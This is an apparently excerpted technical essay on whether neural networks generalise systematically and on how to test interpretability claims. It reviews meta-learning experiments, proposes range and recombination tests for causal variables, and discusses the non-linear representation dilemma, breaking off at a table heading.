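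Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people, who got 80.7% of the phrases right. The network from the best of ten training runs got all of them right when it gave its most probable answer. The runs averaged 92.9%. GPT-4, the strongest general language model they could test in 2023, scored 58%, which fell to 14% when they shuffled the examples. A version of the method also cut the error rate to 0.22% on SCAN's "jump" test, and from about 6% to 0.87% on the COGS tests of nouns and verbs. Lake and Baroni base their claim to have met the 1988 challenge on these results.

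The researchers also reported that the network got everything wrong on SCAN's longer sequences and on the COGS tests with new sentence structures. Their explanation was that practice helps with a new phrase only when the episode it appears in resembles the practice episodes.

### New phrases in the same language

In 2026, Goodale and Mascarenhas retested a network variant that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers and described as perfectly systematic. They kept the test language and the worked examples, and changed only the phrase to translate. They generated 100 random phrases and tested the network on each one under every assignment of words to colours. Changing the assignment only relabels the colours, so it should make no difference, just as it makes no difference whether English speakers say "sofa" or "chesterfield".

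The network translated 51 of the phrases correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network on one phrase. If blue is the colour that the examples show only by itself, the phrase is "red surround blue after blue thrice", and the right answer is three blues followed by red, blue, red. Over 4,320 assignments, the network gave this answer 46% of the time. Another 24% of its answers would be right if one grouped the words differently, and the remaining 30% were wrong under any grouping. Yet the network had succeeded on "blue surround blue after blue thrice", one of Lake and Baroni's own test phrases. The answer to that phrase is six blue circles, so a network can get it right without getting the order right.

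Lake suggested privately that the fixed order of the worked examples might be to blame, so Goodale and Mascarenhas also tried shuffling them. Accuracy rose to 64%. They point out that this is unsystematic in its own way, because the order of the examples carries no information about the language. Accuracy also depended on which colour appeared only by itself:

| Colour shown only by itself | Correct, fixed order | Correct, shuffled order |
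|---|---|---|
| Green | 62% | 73% |
| Blue | 56% | 60% |
| Red | 54% | 76% |
| Purple | 50% | 69% |
| Pink | 38% | 67% |
| Yellow | 16% | 41% |

Nothing in the language distinguishes yellow from green. If the network applied "surround" to whatever colour was next to it, the two rows would be the same.

### Rules outside the practised range

Goodale and Mascarenhas then replaced "thrice" with rules that repeat a colour a different number of times. In Lake and Baroni's practice episodes, every rule had produced between two and eight items. Accuracy fell as the number of repetitions rose from two to eight, roughly in line with how rarely the longer rules had come up in practice. The network failed at nine repetitions. It also failed at one, where the rule leaves the colour as it is, so limited memory can't be the whole explanation. Outside the practised range, it couldn't even copy an answer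 from its worked examples.

They also trained new networks on different mixtures of rules. A network trained on rules of every length from two to eight except four still couldn't reliably handle rules of length four. When all lengths were equally common in training, the network struggled to generalise at all.

In Lake and Baroni's supplementary material, the network reached over 99% on 26 rules it had never practised. This seems to conflict with the results above, but each of those rules produced exactly eight items, which is within the practised range, and the test phrases applied the new rule to single colour words, with no other function. The network can evidently learn a new arrangement of a familiar length, but this doesn't show that it has a variable for the number of repetitions, which it could set to nine as easily as to five.

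In an earlier critique, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), Woydt, Wüst and colleagues questioned how new the languages were. If we ignore the choice of words and colours, 179 of Lake and Baroni's 200 validation languages had a set of functions that had already occurred in training. The network could therefore have memorised sets of functions and used the examples only to work out which word had which meaning. Even so, when Woydt and colleagues ran the network ten times on each phrase, it scored only 41% on the worst language, where it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice". Some of these errors may be due to ambiguous phrases, since "red before blue twice" can mean that only blue repeats or that the whole sequence does. But the network switched between readings, whereas a systematic reader would stick to one.

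Lake and Baroni don't appear to have published a reply to the 2026 experiments. The closest thing is Irie and Lake's earlier defence of the general approach, *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024). It argues that networks can overcome several classic weaknesses if training gives them both an incentive to improve a particular skill and the chance to practise it. In a separate experiment, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* found that a network with similar practice could handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples.

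The defence from practice applies to the failures at one and nine repetitions, which Lake and Baroni's account would have predicted. It doesn't apply to the 49 phrases that failed under at least some labellings, because those used the original language and rules. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people wouldn't fail in these ways, but they didn't test this. It is hard to imagine someone who can repeat a colour three or five times being unable to repeat it four times.

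None of these critics looked inside the network for the supposedly missing representations. Their experiments are good evidence that it behaves unsystematically, but it could still have a representation of "surround" that works for every colour and that later layers use badly.

### Represented but not used

Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, found a network of roughly this kind. They built prediction tasks from six modules, each a set of weights for a small network. Mixing two modules in some proportion gives a new small network, which turns an input *x* into an output *y*. A transformer is given several pairs of *x* and *y* from one mixture and has to predict *y* for another *x*, without information about which modules are in the mixture. They trained the transformer on 12 of the 15 possible module pairs and kept the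 other three for the test.

The transformer did fairly well on mixtures of the 12 familiar pairs and failed on the other three. A linear probe trained only on the familiar pairs could still read the mixture, meaning the modules and their proportions, from the transformer's activations on the three new pairs. The activations therefore contained the right description of each new task, in the same format as for the old tasks, even though the transformer gave the wrong answer.

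A control experiment suggests why. Kobayashi and colleagues gave the transformer tasks with random weights that no mixture of the six modules could produce, and it did modestly well on those too. So it had probably learned, at least in part, to fit the examples directly without using the modules. Under Vegner and colleagues' definition, a network must use its representations as well as have them, so the transformer lacked representational systematicity on the new pairs.

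Kobayashi and colleagues then changed the design so that the transformer could pass on only a short code. A second component used the code to mix a set of learned modules into a small network, which made the prediction. The combined system succeeded on the three new pairs. It failed completely on the tasks with random weights, as one would expect from a system that could work only through the modules. They also showed by construction that a transformer can do the same computation without the extra component, although ordinary training hadn't found that solution.

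Separating the two stages doesn't always help. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* compared ordinary transformers with transformers that had a similar bottleneck, and generally found little difference across a range of tasks. The bottleneck learned to extract the right variables, but the later processing didn't use them well. One likely reason for the different outcome is that Kobayashi and colleagues' second component was built to combine modules in the same way as the process that generated the tasks, so it only had to learn what the modules were.

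### Whether scale helps

Six modules is very few. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) used a similar family of tasks with up to 32 modules, and in some experiments combined as many as seven in a single task. It tested plain feedforward networks, which received a description of the task along with the input. Performance on withheld combinations improved as the number of tasks and the size of the network increased, often to nearly perfect. The number of training tasks that a network needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. *Attention as a Hypernetwork* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that more data and larger models also made transformers generalise to new combinations on an abstract reasoning task.

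Redhardt and colleagues explain why a larger network can generalise better even though it also has more room to memorise. As the number of modules grows, memorising soon takes more neurons than generalising. With *M* modules and *K* of them in each task, the number of tasks grows roughly as *M* to the power *K*. But they proved that a network can approximate the whole family to within an error ε using on the order of 1/√ε + *M* neurons. For a fixed error, each extra module adds only a constant number of neurons, while the number of tasks to memorise grows much faster. The proof shows that a compact solution exists, but whether training is guaranteed to find it remains an open question.

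Scale also doesn't help if the training tasks leave certain gaps. A network can't learn a module that never appears in training. It also struggles when the modules fall into two groups that never mix in training, because different sets of modules could then produce the same training data but different data for the withheld tasks. Performance also suffers when some modules are rare, though not when a few are very common. These experiments only recombined modules at the strengths used in training, between 0.5 and 1, so they don't test whether a network could handle a module at strength 2.

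Redhardt and colleagues also tested whether the parts of a task become linearly decodable when a network generalises. They trained a linear probe to recover the modules and their strengths from the network's hidden activations, and scored it on withheld tasks with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. In one condition, the network received only examples of the task. A linear probe on those examples scored −0.23, worse than guessing the average, but a probe on the network's third layer scored 0.90. The network had evidently inferred the parts and encoded them linearly. In another condition, the input listed the parts explicitly, and networks that failed to generalise lost this information in their deeper layers. Across network sizes and amounts of data, decodability correlated very closely with success on new combinations.

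Some of this connection is inevitable. Redhardt and colleagues proved that if a network gives the right outputs on nearly all tasks, and the tasks differ enough from one another, then it must be possible to recover the parts, because the outputs are enough to identify the task. The proof doesn't require the recovery to be linear, so the linear format is a discovery about these networks. But parts can be decodable without the network combining them correctly. Kobayashi and colleagues' transformer had linearly decodable parts and still failed, so a researcher who finds the parts with a probe can't infer that the network will behave systematically.

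It is less clear whether any of this carries over to large models trained on natural data. Redhardt and colleagues tested four image generators on prompts like "a panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". Each model drew correct images more often for the kinds of prompt whose parts were easier to decode from its activations, and decodability accounted for between 49% and 76% of the variation in success. Some of that may reflect difficulty, because a crowded scene is harder both to draw and to decode. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that the variety of combinations in the training data mattered more than the amount of data, and that two widely used vision models, DINO and CLIP, generalised only partly. Natural data comes with no list of its underlying parts, so nobody can check whether the training set covered enough of their combinations.

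## The standard stated as two tests

A probe could read the right modules from Kobayashi and colleagues' transformer even on tasks the transformer got wrong. A strict standard for variables therefore has to test both whether researchers can read the proposed variable and what happens when they change it.

No one seems to have published this standard as a single definition, so it has to be assembled from several sources. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) supplies the basic terms, in which a variable has a range of possible values and an intervention fixes it at one of them. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask whether a variable might exist only on the narrow set of inputs researchers used to find it. The distinction between new values and new combinations of old values comes from work on image models,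 including *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021). "Range test" and "recombination test" are convenient names for the two halves of the standard, not established terms.

### The definition

Suppose an algorithm has two variables, Z and W, and the possible values of Z form a set V. Researchers propose that part of a network's activations holds Z. Their interpretation consists of a rule for reading Z from an activation and a rule for writing a new value of Z into an activation without changing anything else. They fit both rules on inputs whose pairs of values (Z, W) form a set S.

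- In the range test, researchers write a value of Z that belongs to V but occurs in none of the pairs in S. W keeps a value that does occur in S.
- In the recombination test, researchers write a value of Z that occurs in S, in a case where W also has a value that occurs in S, but the two values never occur together in S.

An intervention succeeds if the network's output matches the output of the algorithm with Z set to the new value and W unchanged.

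Let S_Z and S_W be the sets of values of Z and W that occur in S. The range test uses pairs from (V \ S_Z) × S_W, and the recombination test uses pairs from (S_Z × S_W) \ S. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) calls the full grid S_Z × S_W the Cartesian-product extension of S and notes that some of the new combinations may not be reasonable. If the algorithm has no answer for a pair, that pair can't be part of the test.

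The recombination test needs only interchange interventions, because some input in S already contains each value. The range test is harder to run because it needs new values. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe the usual way of building an alignment map, which defines the map only on activations that some input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that in practice researchers may be able to check an abstraction only on states that arise from the model itself. If an input containing the new value exists, researchers can copy the value from there. Otherwise they have to write it by extending the pattern they found at the old values, so the result depends on that pattern as well as on the feature.

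### Four networks that add

Suppose a network takes two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, each from 0 to 4, and has learned to output the correct sum for all 25 pairs. Researchers fit an interpretation of *a* on 24 of the pairs, leaving out (4, 4). For the range test, they run the network on (1, 2) and intervene to set *a* to 7, so the right answer is 9. For the recombination test, they run it on (1, 4) and set *a* to 4, so the right answer is 8. Networks that give the same answers on all 25 pairs can respond very differently to these interventions.

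The two-direction network stores *a* and *b* along perpendicular directions, so its activation is the point (*a*, *b*). Its later layers add the two coordinates. Setting *a* to 7 moves the activation from (1, 2) to (7, 2), and the network outputs 9. Copying the first coordinate of (4, 1) into (1, 4) gives (4, 4), and the network outputs 8.

The pair network works like the stored list of four sentences. It has one unit for each of the 25 pairs and outputs the sum stored for the most active unit. A probe can read *a* perfectly by giving each unit a weight equal to its value of *a*. Suppose researchers start from (1, 2) and push the activation in the probe's direction until the probe reads 7. This raises the units for *a* = 4 to about 0.18, but the unit for (1, 2) remains the most active at about 1.04, so the network still outputs 3. Applying the same method to (1, 4) leaves the output at 5.

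Those researchers would have noticed a problem earlier, because their method also fails on pairs inside S. They could switch to a table that lists which unit to turn on for each of the 24 pairs. Every intervention within S would then succeed, but the table has no entry for (4, 4) and none for 7. The network does have a unit for (4, 4), which it uses when someone types 4 + 4, but the researchers can't find that unit by combining what they know about 4 in the first position and 4 in the second.

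The pair network fails partly because of how its later layers use the units. If those layers instead multiplied each unit's activity by its stored sum and added up the results, a suitable direction would raise *a* without changing *b*, and the output would be right even at 7. The tests therefore assess a feature together with the computation that uses it.

The saturating network stores *a* and *b* as the two-direction network does, but its later layers receive the smaller of *a* and 4. Setting *a* to 7 therefore gives 4 + 2 = 6, while the held-out pair gives 8. Schott and colleagues found something similar in 2021, when they trained over 2,000 image models to predict properties such as an object's size. For sizes outside the training range, the models tended to predict a size inside it, closer to the average.

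The circle network stores *b* along a line and *a* as an angle on a circle, with 72 degrees between consecutive numbers. Its later layers convert the angle back into a number from 0 to 4 and add *b*. If we replace the angle for 1 with the angle for 4 on the input (1, 4), the network outputs 4 + 4 = 8. Setting *a* to 7 means turning through 7 × 72 = 504 degrees, which is one full circle plus 144 degrees, the angle for 2. When *b* is 2, the network therefore outputs 2 + 2 = 4.

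| Network | *a* set to 7, *b* = 2 (right answer 9) | Held-out pair (4, 4) (right answer 8) | Range test | Recombination test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two directions | 9 | 8 | Pass | Pass |
| One unit per pair | 3 | 5 | Fail | Fail |
| Saturating | 6 | 8 | Fail | Pass |
| Circle | 4 | 8 | Fail | Pass |

A network can also pass the range test and fail the recombination test, so neither test makes the other redundant. An example would be a network like the two-direction one, except that it subtracts 1 whenever both numbers are at least 4. Setting *a* to 7 while *b* is 2 gives 9, which is correct, but the held-out pair, 4 and 4, gives 7 instead of 8. This network would also get 4 + 4 wrong on ordinary input.

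The circle network fails only because the proposed algorithm is ordinary addition. If the researchers had proposed that *a* starts again at 0 after 4, 7 and 2 would be the same value and 4 would be the right answer. Nothing in the range from 0 to 4 decides between these proposals. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) makes the general point that for any finite window of data, infinitely many processes agree as closely as one likes inside the window and differ arbitrarily outside it. Researchers therefore have to state the algorithm, including what it does at 7, before they run the test. They also can't infer the algorithm from the subject matter. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the language model Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

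### What the model learned and what the researchers fitted

Both tests are relative to S, the pairs researchers used to fit their interpretation. S is easy to confuse with the range of values the model was trained on. In the example, 7 is outside both.

Now suppose that a network learned to add numbers from 0 to 9, but researchers study it only on numbers from 0 to 4. The network stores *a* in two coordinates. The first holds *a* up to a maximum of 4, and the second holds the remainder, so 7 is stored as 4 and 3. Given 7 + 2, the network computes 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. The researchers find only the first coordinate, because the second was 0 on every input they studied. When they set the first coordinate to 7, its effect levels off at 4, and the network outputs 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. The network can add 7 correctly, so the failure counts against the researchers' interpretation, which covers only part of the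 variable.

A failure at a value outside both ranges is harder to interpret. The saturating network may have a good variable with only five possible values, because it never needed a sixth, or the feature may not be a variable at all. Success at a value outside both ranges is more impressive than success at one the model has practised, because nothing in training rewarded the network for succeeding there.

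Strong systematicity is hard to test in a large language model because researchers don't know what the model saw in training. This is less of an obstacle to testing an interpretation, because researchers choose S themselves and can always tell whether a value or pair is new to the interpretation.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the same distinction in a child. Suppose she is shown two shapes and two faces, and can judge whether both pairs match or both differ. One explanation is that an internal state of hers represents sameness. If she knows "up" from "down" but fails when arrows replace the faces, they would conclude that this state represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain. They raise the same worry about distributed alignment search, since a more powerful search is also better at fitting peculiarities of its inputs.

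### Scoring against a control

The share of interventions that succeed is not a good score by itself, because some would succeed whatever the researchers did. If *a* is already 4 and they set it to 4, doing nothing gives the right answer. On a task with only two possible answers, a useless intervention will often give the right one by luck.

A simple correction compares the feature with a control. Let *p* be the proposed feature's success rate and *c* the control's, measured on the same inputs with the same target values. The score is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), which is 1 for a feature that always works and 0 for one that does only as well as the control. The neuron H₁ in the AND network agreed with the algorithm on 94% of swaps, but its score is 0.75 when the control is a network that always answers "false".

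For a fair comparison, the control should have as many coordinates as the feature, come from the same layer and be fitted by the same procedure. One option is to repeat the whole fit after shuffling the values of *a* among the inputs. The intervention on the control should also be as large as the one on the feature, because a big enough push in almost any direction will change a network's output. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) constructs its edits so that their size can be compared with the displacements that interchange interventions produce. In the two-direction network, no swap within S moves *a* by more than 4, but changing it from 1 to 7 moves it by 6, so a control for the range test should also move the activation by 6.

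Each test needs its own score. The saturating network and the circle network succeed perfectly on the held-out pair and fail completely at 7, so an average would wrongly suggest that each is a half-finished version of the two-direction network.

### Weaker and stronger versions

The difficulty of the recombination test depends heavily on which pairs are in S. If S contains 24 of the 25 pairs, only one new pair is left to try. If S contains just the nine pairs that include a 0, every number still occurs in both positions, and there are 16 new pairs to try. If S contains only (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), every number again occurs in both positions, but *a* always equals *b*, so the researchers can't tell which of the two they have found, just as they couldn't tell the number of pens from the cost.

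A weak version of the recombination test pairs *a* with one other variable, while a strong version pairs it with every variable in the algorithm and with things that shouldn't matter, such as whether the prompt writes the number as "4" or "four". The strong version quickly becomes too large to run in full, so researchers testing a language model can only sample. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues work through a hand-built network that compares two pairs of shapes. Three shapes in four positions give only 81 inputs, but there are 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources to replace two variables at once.

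The range test has an easier form, in which researchers leave 2 out of S and then write a 2. This is interpolation between values they know, whereas writing a 7 is extrapolation. The saturating network passes the interpolation test. The circle network also passes, even if the researchers wrongly assume that *a* lies on a straight line and place 2 halfway between 1 and 3. That point is inside the circle, at about 0.31 of the normal distance from the centre, but it is at the right angle, and the later layers use only the angle.

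Interpolation isn't always easier, however. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied addition in a simplified network in which only the final layer learns. They proved that such a network's accuracy on new pairs doesn't depend on whether the pairs require interpolation or extrapolation. They found the same in experiments with ordinary deep networks, with one exception.

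The same work shows why it can be useful to grade answers instead of marking them right or wrong. After training, one of these simplified networks calculates the answer for a familiar pair by adding three learned amounts: one for the first number, one for the second, and one for that particular pair. For a new pair, the third amount is missing. The answer therefore falls short by a constant factor,

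*m* = *ps* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*s*),

where *p* is how many numbers the network has seen paired with every other number, and *s* measures how strongly its activations encode single numbers as opposed to whole pairs. Suppose the numbers run from −4 to 4, the network has practised only the pairs that include a 0, and *s* is 0.4. Then *p* is 1 and *m* is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so the network's answer to 4 + 4 is about 5.3. If the activations encode no whole pairs, *s* is 0.5 and *m* is 1. Convolutional networks that added pictures of digits showed the same kind of shrinkage, and it became smaller when they practised on more pairs.

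Lippl and Stachenfeld measured networks' answers on new inputs, not their responses to interventions, but an intervention could fall short in the same way. On an all-or-nothing score, 5.3 would then rate no better than a random number. A graded score could show that the network produced two thirds of the right answer, which suggests a mixture of the two-direction network and the pair network.

Graded scores can also overstate a network's success. When researchers change *a* from 1 to 7, the sum should rise by 6. In the saturating network it rises by 3, half the correct amount, and in the circle network it rises by 1. But the circle network's rise is a coincidence, because setting *a* to 6 leaves the sum unchanged and setting it to 5 lowers it. A graded range test therefore needs several new values.

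Researchers also have to choose how to combine the errors. In the framework of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, they pick a measure of how close two outcomes are, a distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. They can then set a cutoff for calling the algorithm an approximate abstraction of the network. One example from the framework compares exact addition with an algorithm that uses only multiples of ten. The algorithm rounds both numbers down before adding them, so 17 + 25 becomes 10 + 20 = 30, while the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The two results differ by 10 whenever the final digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The average error is therefore 4.5, but the worst is 10. For a claim that a feature is a variable, the worst case seems at least as relevant as the average, since a variable is supposed to work for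 each of its values.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) replaces the single accuracy figure with a search for regions of the input space where the interpretation holds without exception. For the saturating network, such a search would return "*a* is at most 4", which is much more informative than a score averaged over values above and below the limit.

### Held-out accuracy, disentanglement and robustness

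Researchers already test interpretations on inputs they did not use for fitting, but the usual way of doing this is much less demanding. Suppose they write each of the 25 sums in ten different wordings, then hold out 50 of the 250 prompts at random. For any held-out prompt, the chance that the fitting set contains none of the other nine wordings of the same sum is less than one in a million, so an interpretation that is just a table of pairs would get a nearly perfect score. To run the recombination test, researchers have to hold out every wording of 4 + 4.

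Schott and colleagues made the same separation in their benchmark. Their random split held out images at random, so each value of a property had very likely appeared in training. Their composition split removed a whole corner of the grid of properties from training, and their extrapolation split removed every value above a threshold. On the most realistic images, models performed much worse on the composition and extrapolation splits than on the random split.

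Disentanglement is another closely related property. A representation is disentangled if each underlying factor has its own separate part, as *a* and *b* do in three of the four addition networks. Two of those three fail the range test, so disentanglement isn't sufficient for passing it. It isn't sufficient for recombination either. Lachapelle and colleagues trained networks to encode and redraw images of two balls at various heights, with no training image showing both balls in the upper half. Some networks had an ordinary decoder, and others had an additive decoder, which draws each ball separately and adds the drawings together. Both types redrew the training images well, but only the additive type could draw both balls in the upper half. On images of both balls in the upper half, the additive network's encoded heights matched the true heights with a score of 89.5 out of 100, against 73.7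 for the ordinary network.

The additive network was also better disentangled on its training images, so the experiment alone doesn't show which property made the difference. In theory, disentanglement alone isn't enough. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that two decoders can match everywhere in the training range, with their factors perfectly separated, and still differ outside it unless something, such as additivity, restricts the form they can take. Schott and colleagues found a positive correlation of 0.63 between disentanglement and performance, but the methods designed to produce disentanglement did no better on their new values and combinations than ordinary supervised training. Performance was almost perfect when they supplied a perfectly disentangled code for the test images as well, so the difficulty was in producing such a code for images unlike those in training.

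Finally, a feature can pass the tests in a model that is not robust and fail them in one that is. The network that stores 7 as 4 and 3 adds 7 and 2 correctly, yet the feature the researchers found in it fails the range test. The reverse happens in a network whose first layer reduces every number above 4 to 4 but whose later layers can add any numbers. Given 7 + 2, it outputs 6, but if researchers write a 7 into the activation after the first layer, it outputs 9. Copying the activation from an input that contains a 7 would not reveal this, because the first layer has already turned the 7 into a 4.

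## Why success on the tested inputs is not enough

The main argument for testing interventions at new values and in new combinations is that a flexible search can seem to find a variable the network doesn't have. If researchers may use any alignment map, practically every algorithm that gives the right answers has a map with a perfect score, whatever the network computes.

### Causal abstraction in symbols

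Geiger, Harding and Icard define the relation as follows. Let L be a network and H an algorithm. A function τ translates a state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables, and a function ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H abstracts L if

τ(Run(L*ᵢ*)) = Run(H*ω*₍*ᵢ*₎)

for every intervention *i* that ω covers, where L*ᵢ* is the network with that intervention and Run gives the resulting state. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

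The translation starts with an alignment map φ, which must be invertible and converts an activation into new coordinates. Each of the algorithm's variables gets its own group of these coordinates, and some coordinates remain unassigned. After copying a variable's coordinates from the source to the base, researchers apply φ⁻¹ to get an activation that the later layers can use. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation for φ, but the definition also allows other invertible maps.

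### A map that fits any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task if φ is unrestricted. They consider only interventions that use values some input produces, as interchange interventions do.

The network that adds two numbers from 0 to 4 stores them as the point (*a*, *b*) and sums the coordinates. Suppose someone proposes that it instead multiplies the numbers, stores the product as Z, and outputs Z − *ab* + *a* + *b*. This algorithm is right on every ordinary input because Z equals *ab*, but an interchange intervention should show that it doesn't describe the network. If we copy Z from the source (4, 1) to the base (1, 2), the algorithm has Z = 4 and outputs 4 − 2 + 3 = 5, but we have no reason to expect the network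 to do the same.

But we can also number the 25 pairs from 1 to 25, so that (1, 2) is number 8 and (4, 1) is number 22. We define φ to turn each pair's activation into its number written twice, which gives (8, 8) for the base and (22, 22) for the source. We assign the first coordinate to Z and leave the second unassigned. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (22, 8). No ordinary input has these coordinates, so we can choose to have φ⁻¹ map them to the activation (2.5, 2.5). The network adds its coordinates and outputs 5, as the algorithm predicted. There are 600 mixtures like (22, 8), and we can give each one its own activation with the right sum. The multiplication algorithm then scores 100% on a network that never multiplies, because we built the answer to every swap into φ⁻¹.

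The general proof relies on five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, which means that they could all appear on a single numbered list, as all possible texts could.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with a coordinate to spare in each layer.
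- The network solves the task.

Since there are more real numbers than inputs, φ can give each input its own number in every coordinate, as the numbering of the 25 pairs did. After a swap, the variable's coordinate identifies the source and the spare coordinate identifies the base, and together they determine the algorithm's output. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network produce that output. Because networks are continuous, all activations in a small region around this one produce it too. The region contains uncountably many points and there are only countably many mixtures, so each mixture can have its own point, which keeps the map invertible. Repeating this layer by layer completes the proof.

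The assumptions are less demanding than they may look. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights meets the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail because some language models can't produce certain tokens as their top choice, but this seems to be rare.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A map can exist even if no one can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest assigned whole neurons to variables, the next was linear (essentially a rotation), and the most flexible was a reversible neural network, which can bend the space of activations.

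The first experiment used the equality task from the original work on distributed alignment search. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy fell substantially at the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer stored the two equalities separately. With the flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. But the most complex map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

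The results on language models were more extreme. In the indirect object identification task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but the flexible map scored 100% on untrained models of every size.

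The theorem doesn't apply to untrained models, because they don't solve the task. They can still get a perfect score because the score counts only runs with a swap. The swap creates a new mixture of coordinates, and φ⁻¹ can map that mixture to any activation that happens to make the model produce the right name.

### Linear, simple or general

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the multiplication algorithm above. After any linear swap, the network's output is a weighted sum of the four numbers in the base and the source, but under the algorithm it would contain products.

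Sutter and colleagues have good evidence for this remedy from networks whose algorithm they knew. Let *p*, *q* and *r* be three statements about whether two objects are equal. The formula "(*p* and *q*) or (*q* and *r*)" always has the same truth value as "*q* and (*p* or *r*)", but the two have different intermediate steps. The researchers trained one network to use the steps of the first formula. With linear maps, the correct algorithm scored perfectly from the second layer on, while the other scored about 75%. When they trained a network to use the second formula's steps, the correct algorithm again scored perfectly and the wrong one scored about 65%. With the flexible map, both algorithms scored nearly perfectly in both networks.

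But a network may not store its variables linearly. Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that store sequences in onion-like layers, with a symbol's position encoded by the size of a vector. A search limited to linear maps would miss such a variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no such variable in a pretrained large language model, though some features there need more than one dimension. A linear map can still handle a variable that lies on a circle, for instance, by isolating the plane that contains the circle. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, so they may have learned some of the task themselves.

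Another remedy is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, since a powerful enough probe can also memorise what it is supposed to detect. They proposed controls for memorisation and measures of how long a description the probe needs, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled the question. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide whether a linear map with 90% accuracy is better evidence than a complex one with 100%, which is the dilemma in their title. Reporting accuracy at several levels of complexity is still informative. In the largest Pythia model, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later, so the necessary complexity fell as the model learned.

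The third remedy is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. In the main experiment on names, the fitting and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues gave the test sentences new names, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained model, even with the flexible method. For the trained model, the flexible map remained perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. This is the best evidence in the paper for the standard, because changing the test separated a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, without the assumption that variables are linear.

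### From control to prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to the theorem by connecting it to an older problem in the philosophy of computing, rather than by rejecting the strange maps. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that, on a naive account, almost any physical object implements almost any computation, because its states can always be paired with the computation's. Many philosophers hoped that requiring the right causal relations would solve this problem. Sutter and colleagues' result implies that it doesn't, as long as the translation is unrestricted.

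They answer by separating implementation from explanation. They grant that a network implements an algorithm even under a contrived map, since researchers can use the map to control the network as the algorithm prescribes. But such a map may explain very little. Researchers see only a small sample of what a model does and want to know what it will do elsewhere, including after further training. The tasks are also open-ended, so no list of test inputs covers them.

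This is why Geiger, Harding and Icard worry about variables that exist only on the inputs used to find them. In their view, finding an algorithm gives some confidence about new inputs only if the network can fit those inputs into the same algorithm, as the child in their example would have to do when arrows replace the faces. They think this is much more likely when the variable is native to the way the network works than when it exists only through a contrived map.

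They cite a 2025 experiment by Huang and colleagues as evidence that located variables can help with prediction. Huang and colleagues used only linear maps to locate variables in language models, then predicted how the models would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, if the task is to decide whether a price lies between two numbers, an altered version might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The located variables helped to predict the models' behaviour in cases where other methods could fail. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they had matched the new input to the algorithm they already used. This supports the link between causal variables and generalisation, but it is a weaker check than writing a new value into the variable and seeing whether the output changes accordingly.

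Other tools that read activations have done worse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether three families of these tools help an AI agent to judge claims about another model's behaviour. For both models studied, Gemma-3-27B-IT and Qwen3-8B, the agent did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. On 1,294 test cases for Gemma, this held whether the agent was GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Opus 4.8, and Gemini did significantly worse with access to sparse autoencoder features. The result doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because these were general-purpose tools rather than variables that researchers had located with interventions. But it suggests that information about a model's internals doesn't automatically help to predict its behaviour.

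### What each kind of evidence supports

Interventions can support stronger claims than probes, but they also have limits. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains these limits using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with a model's refusals as the example.

| Evidence | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
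|---|---|---|---|
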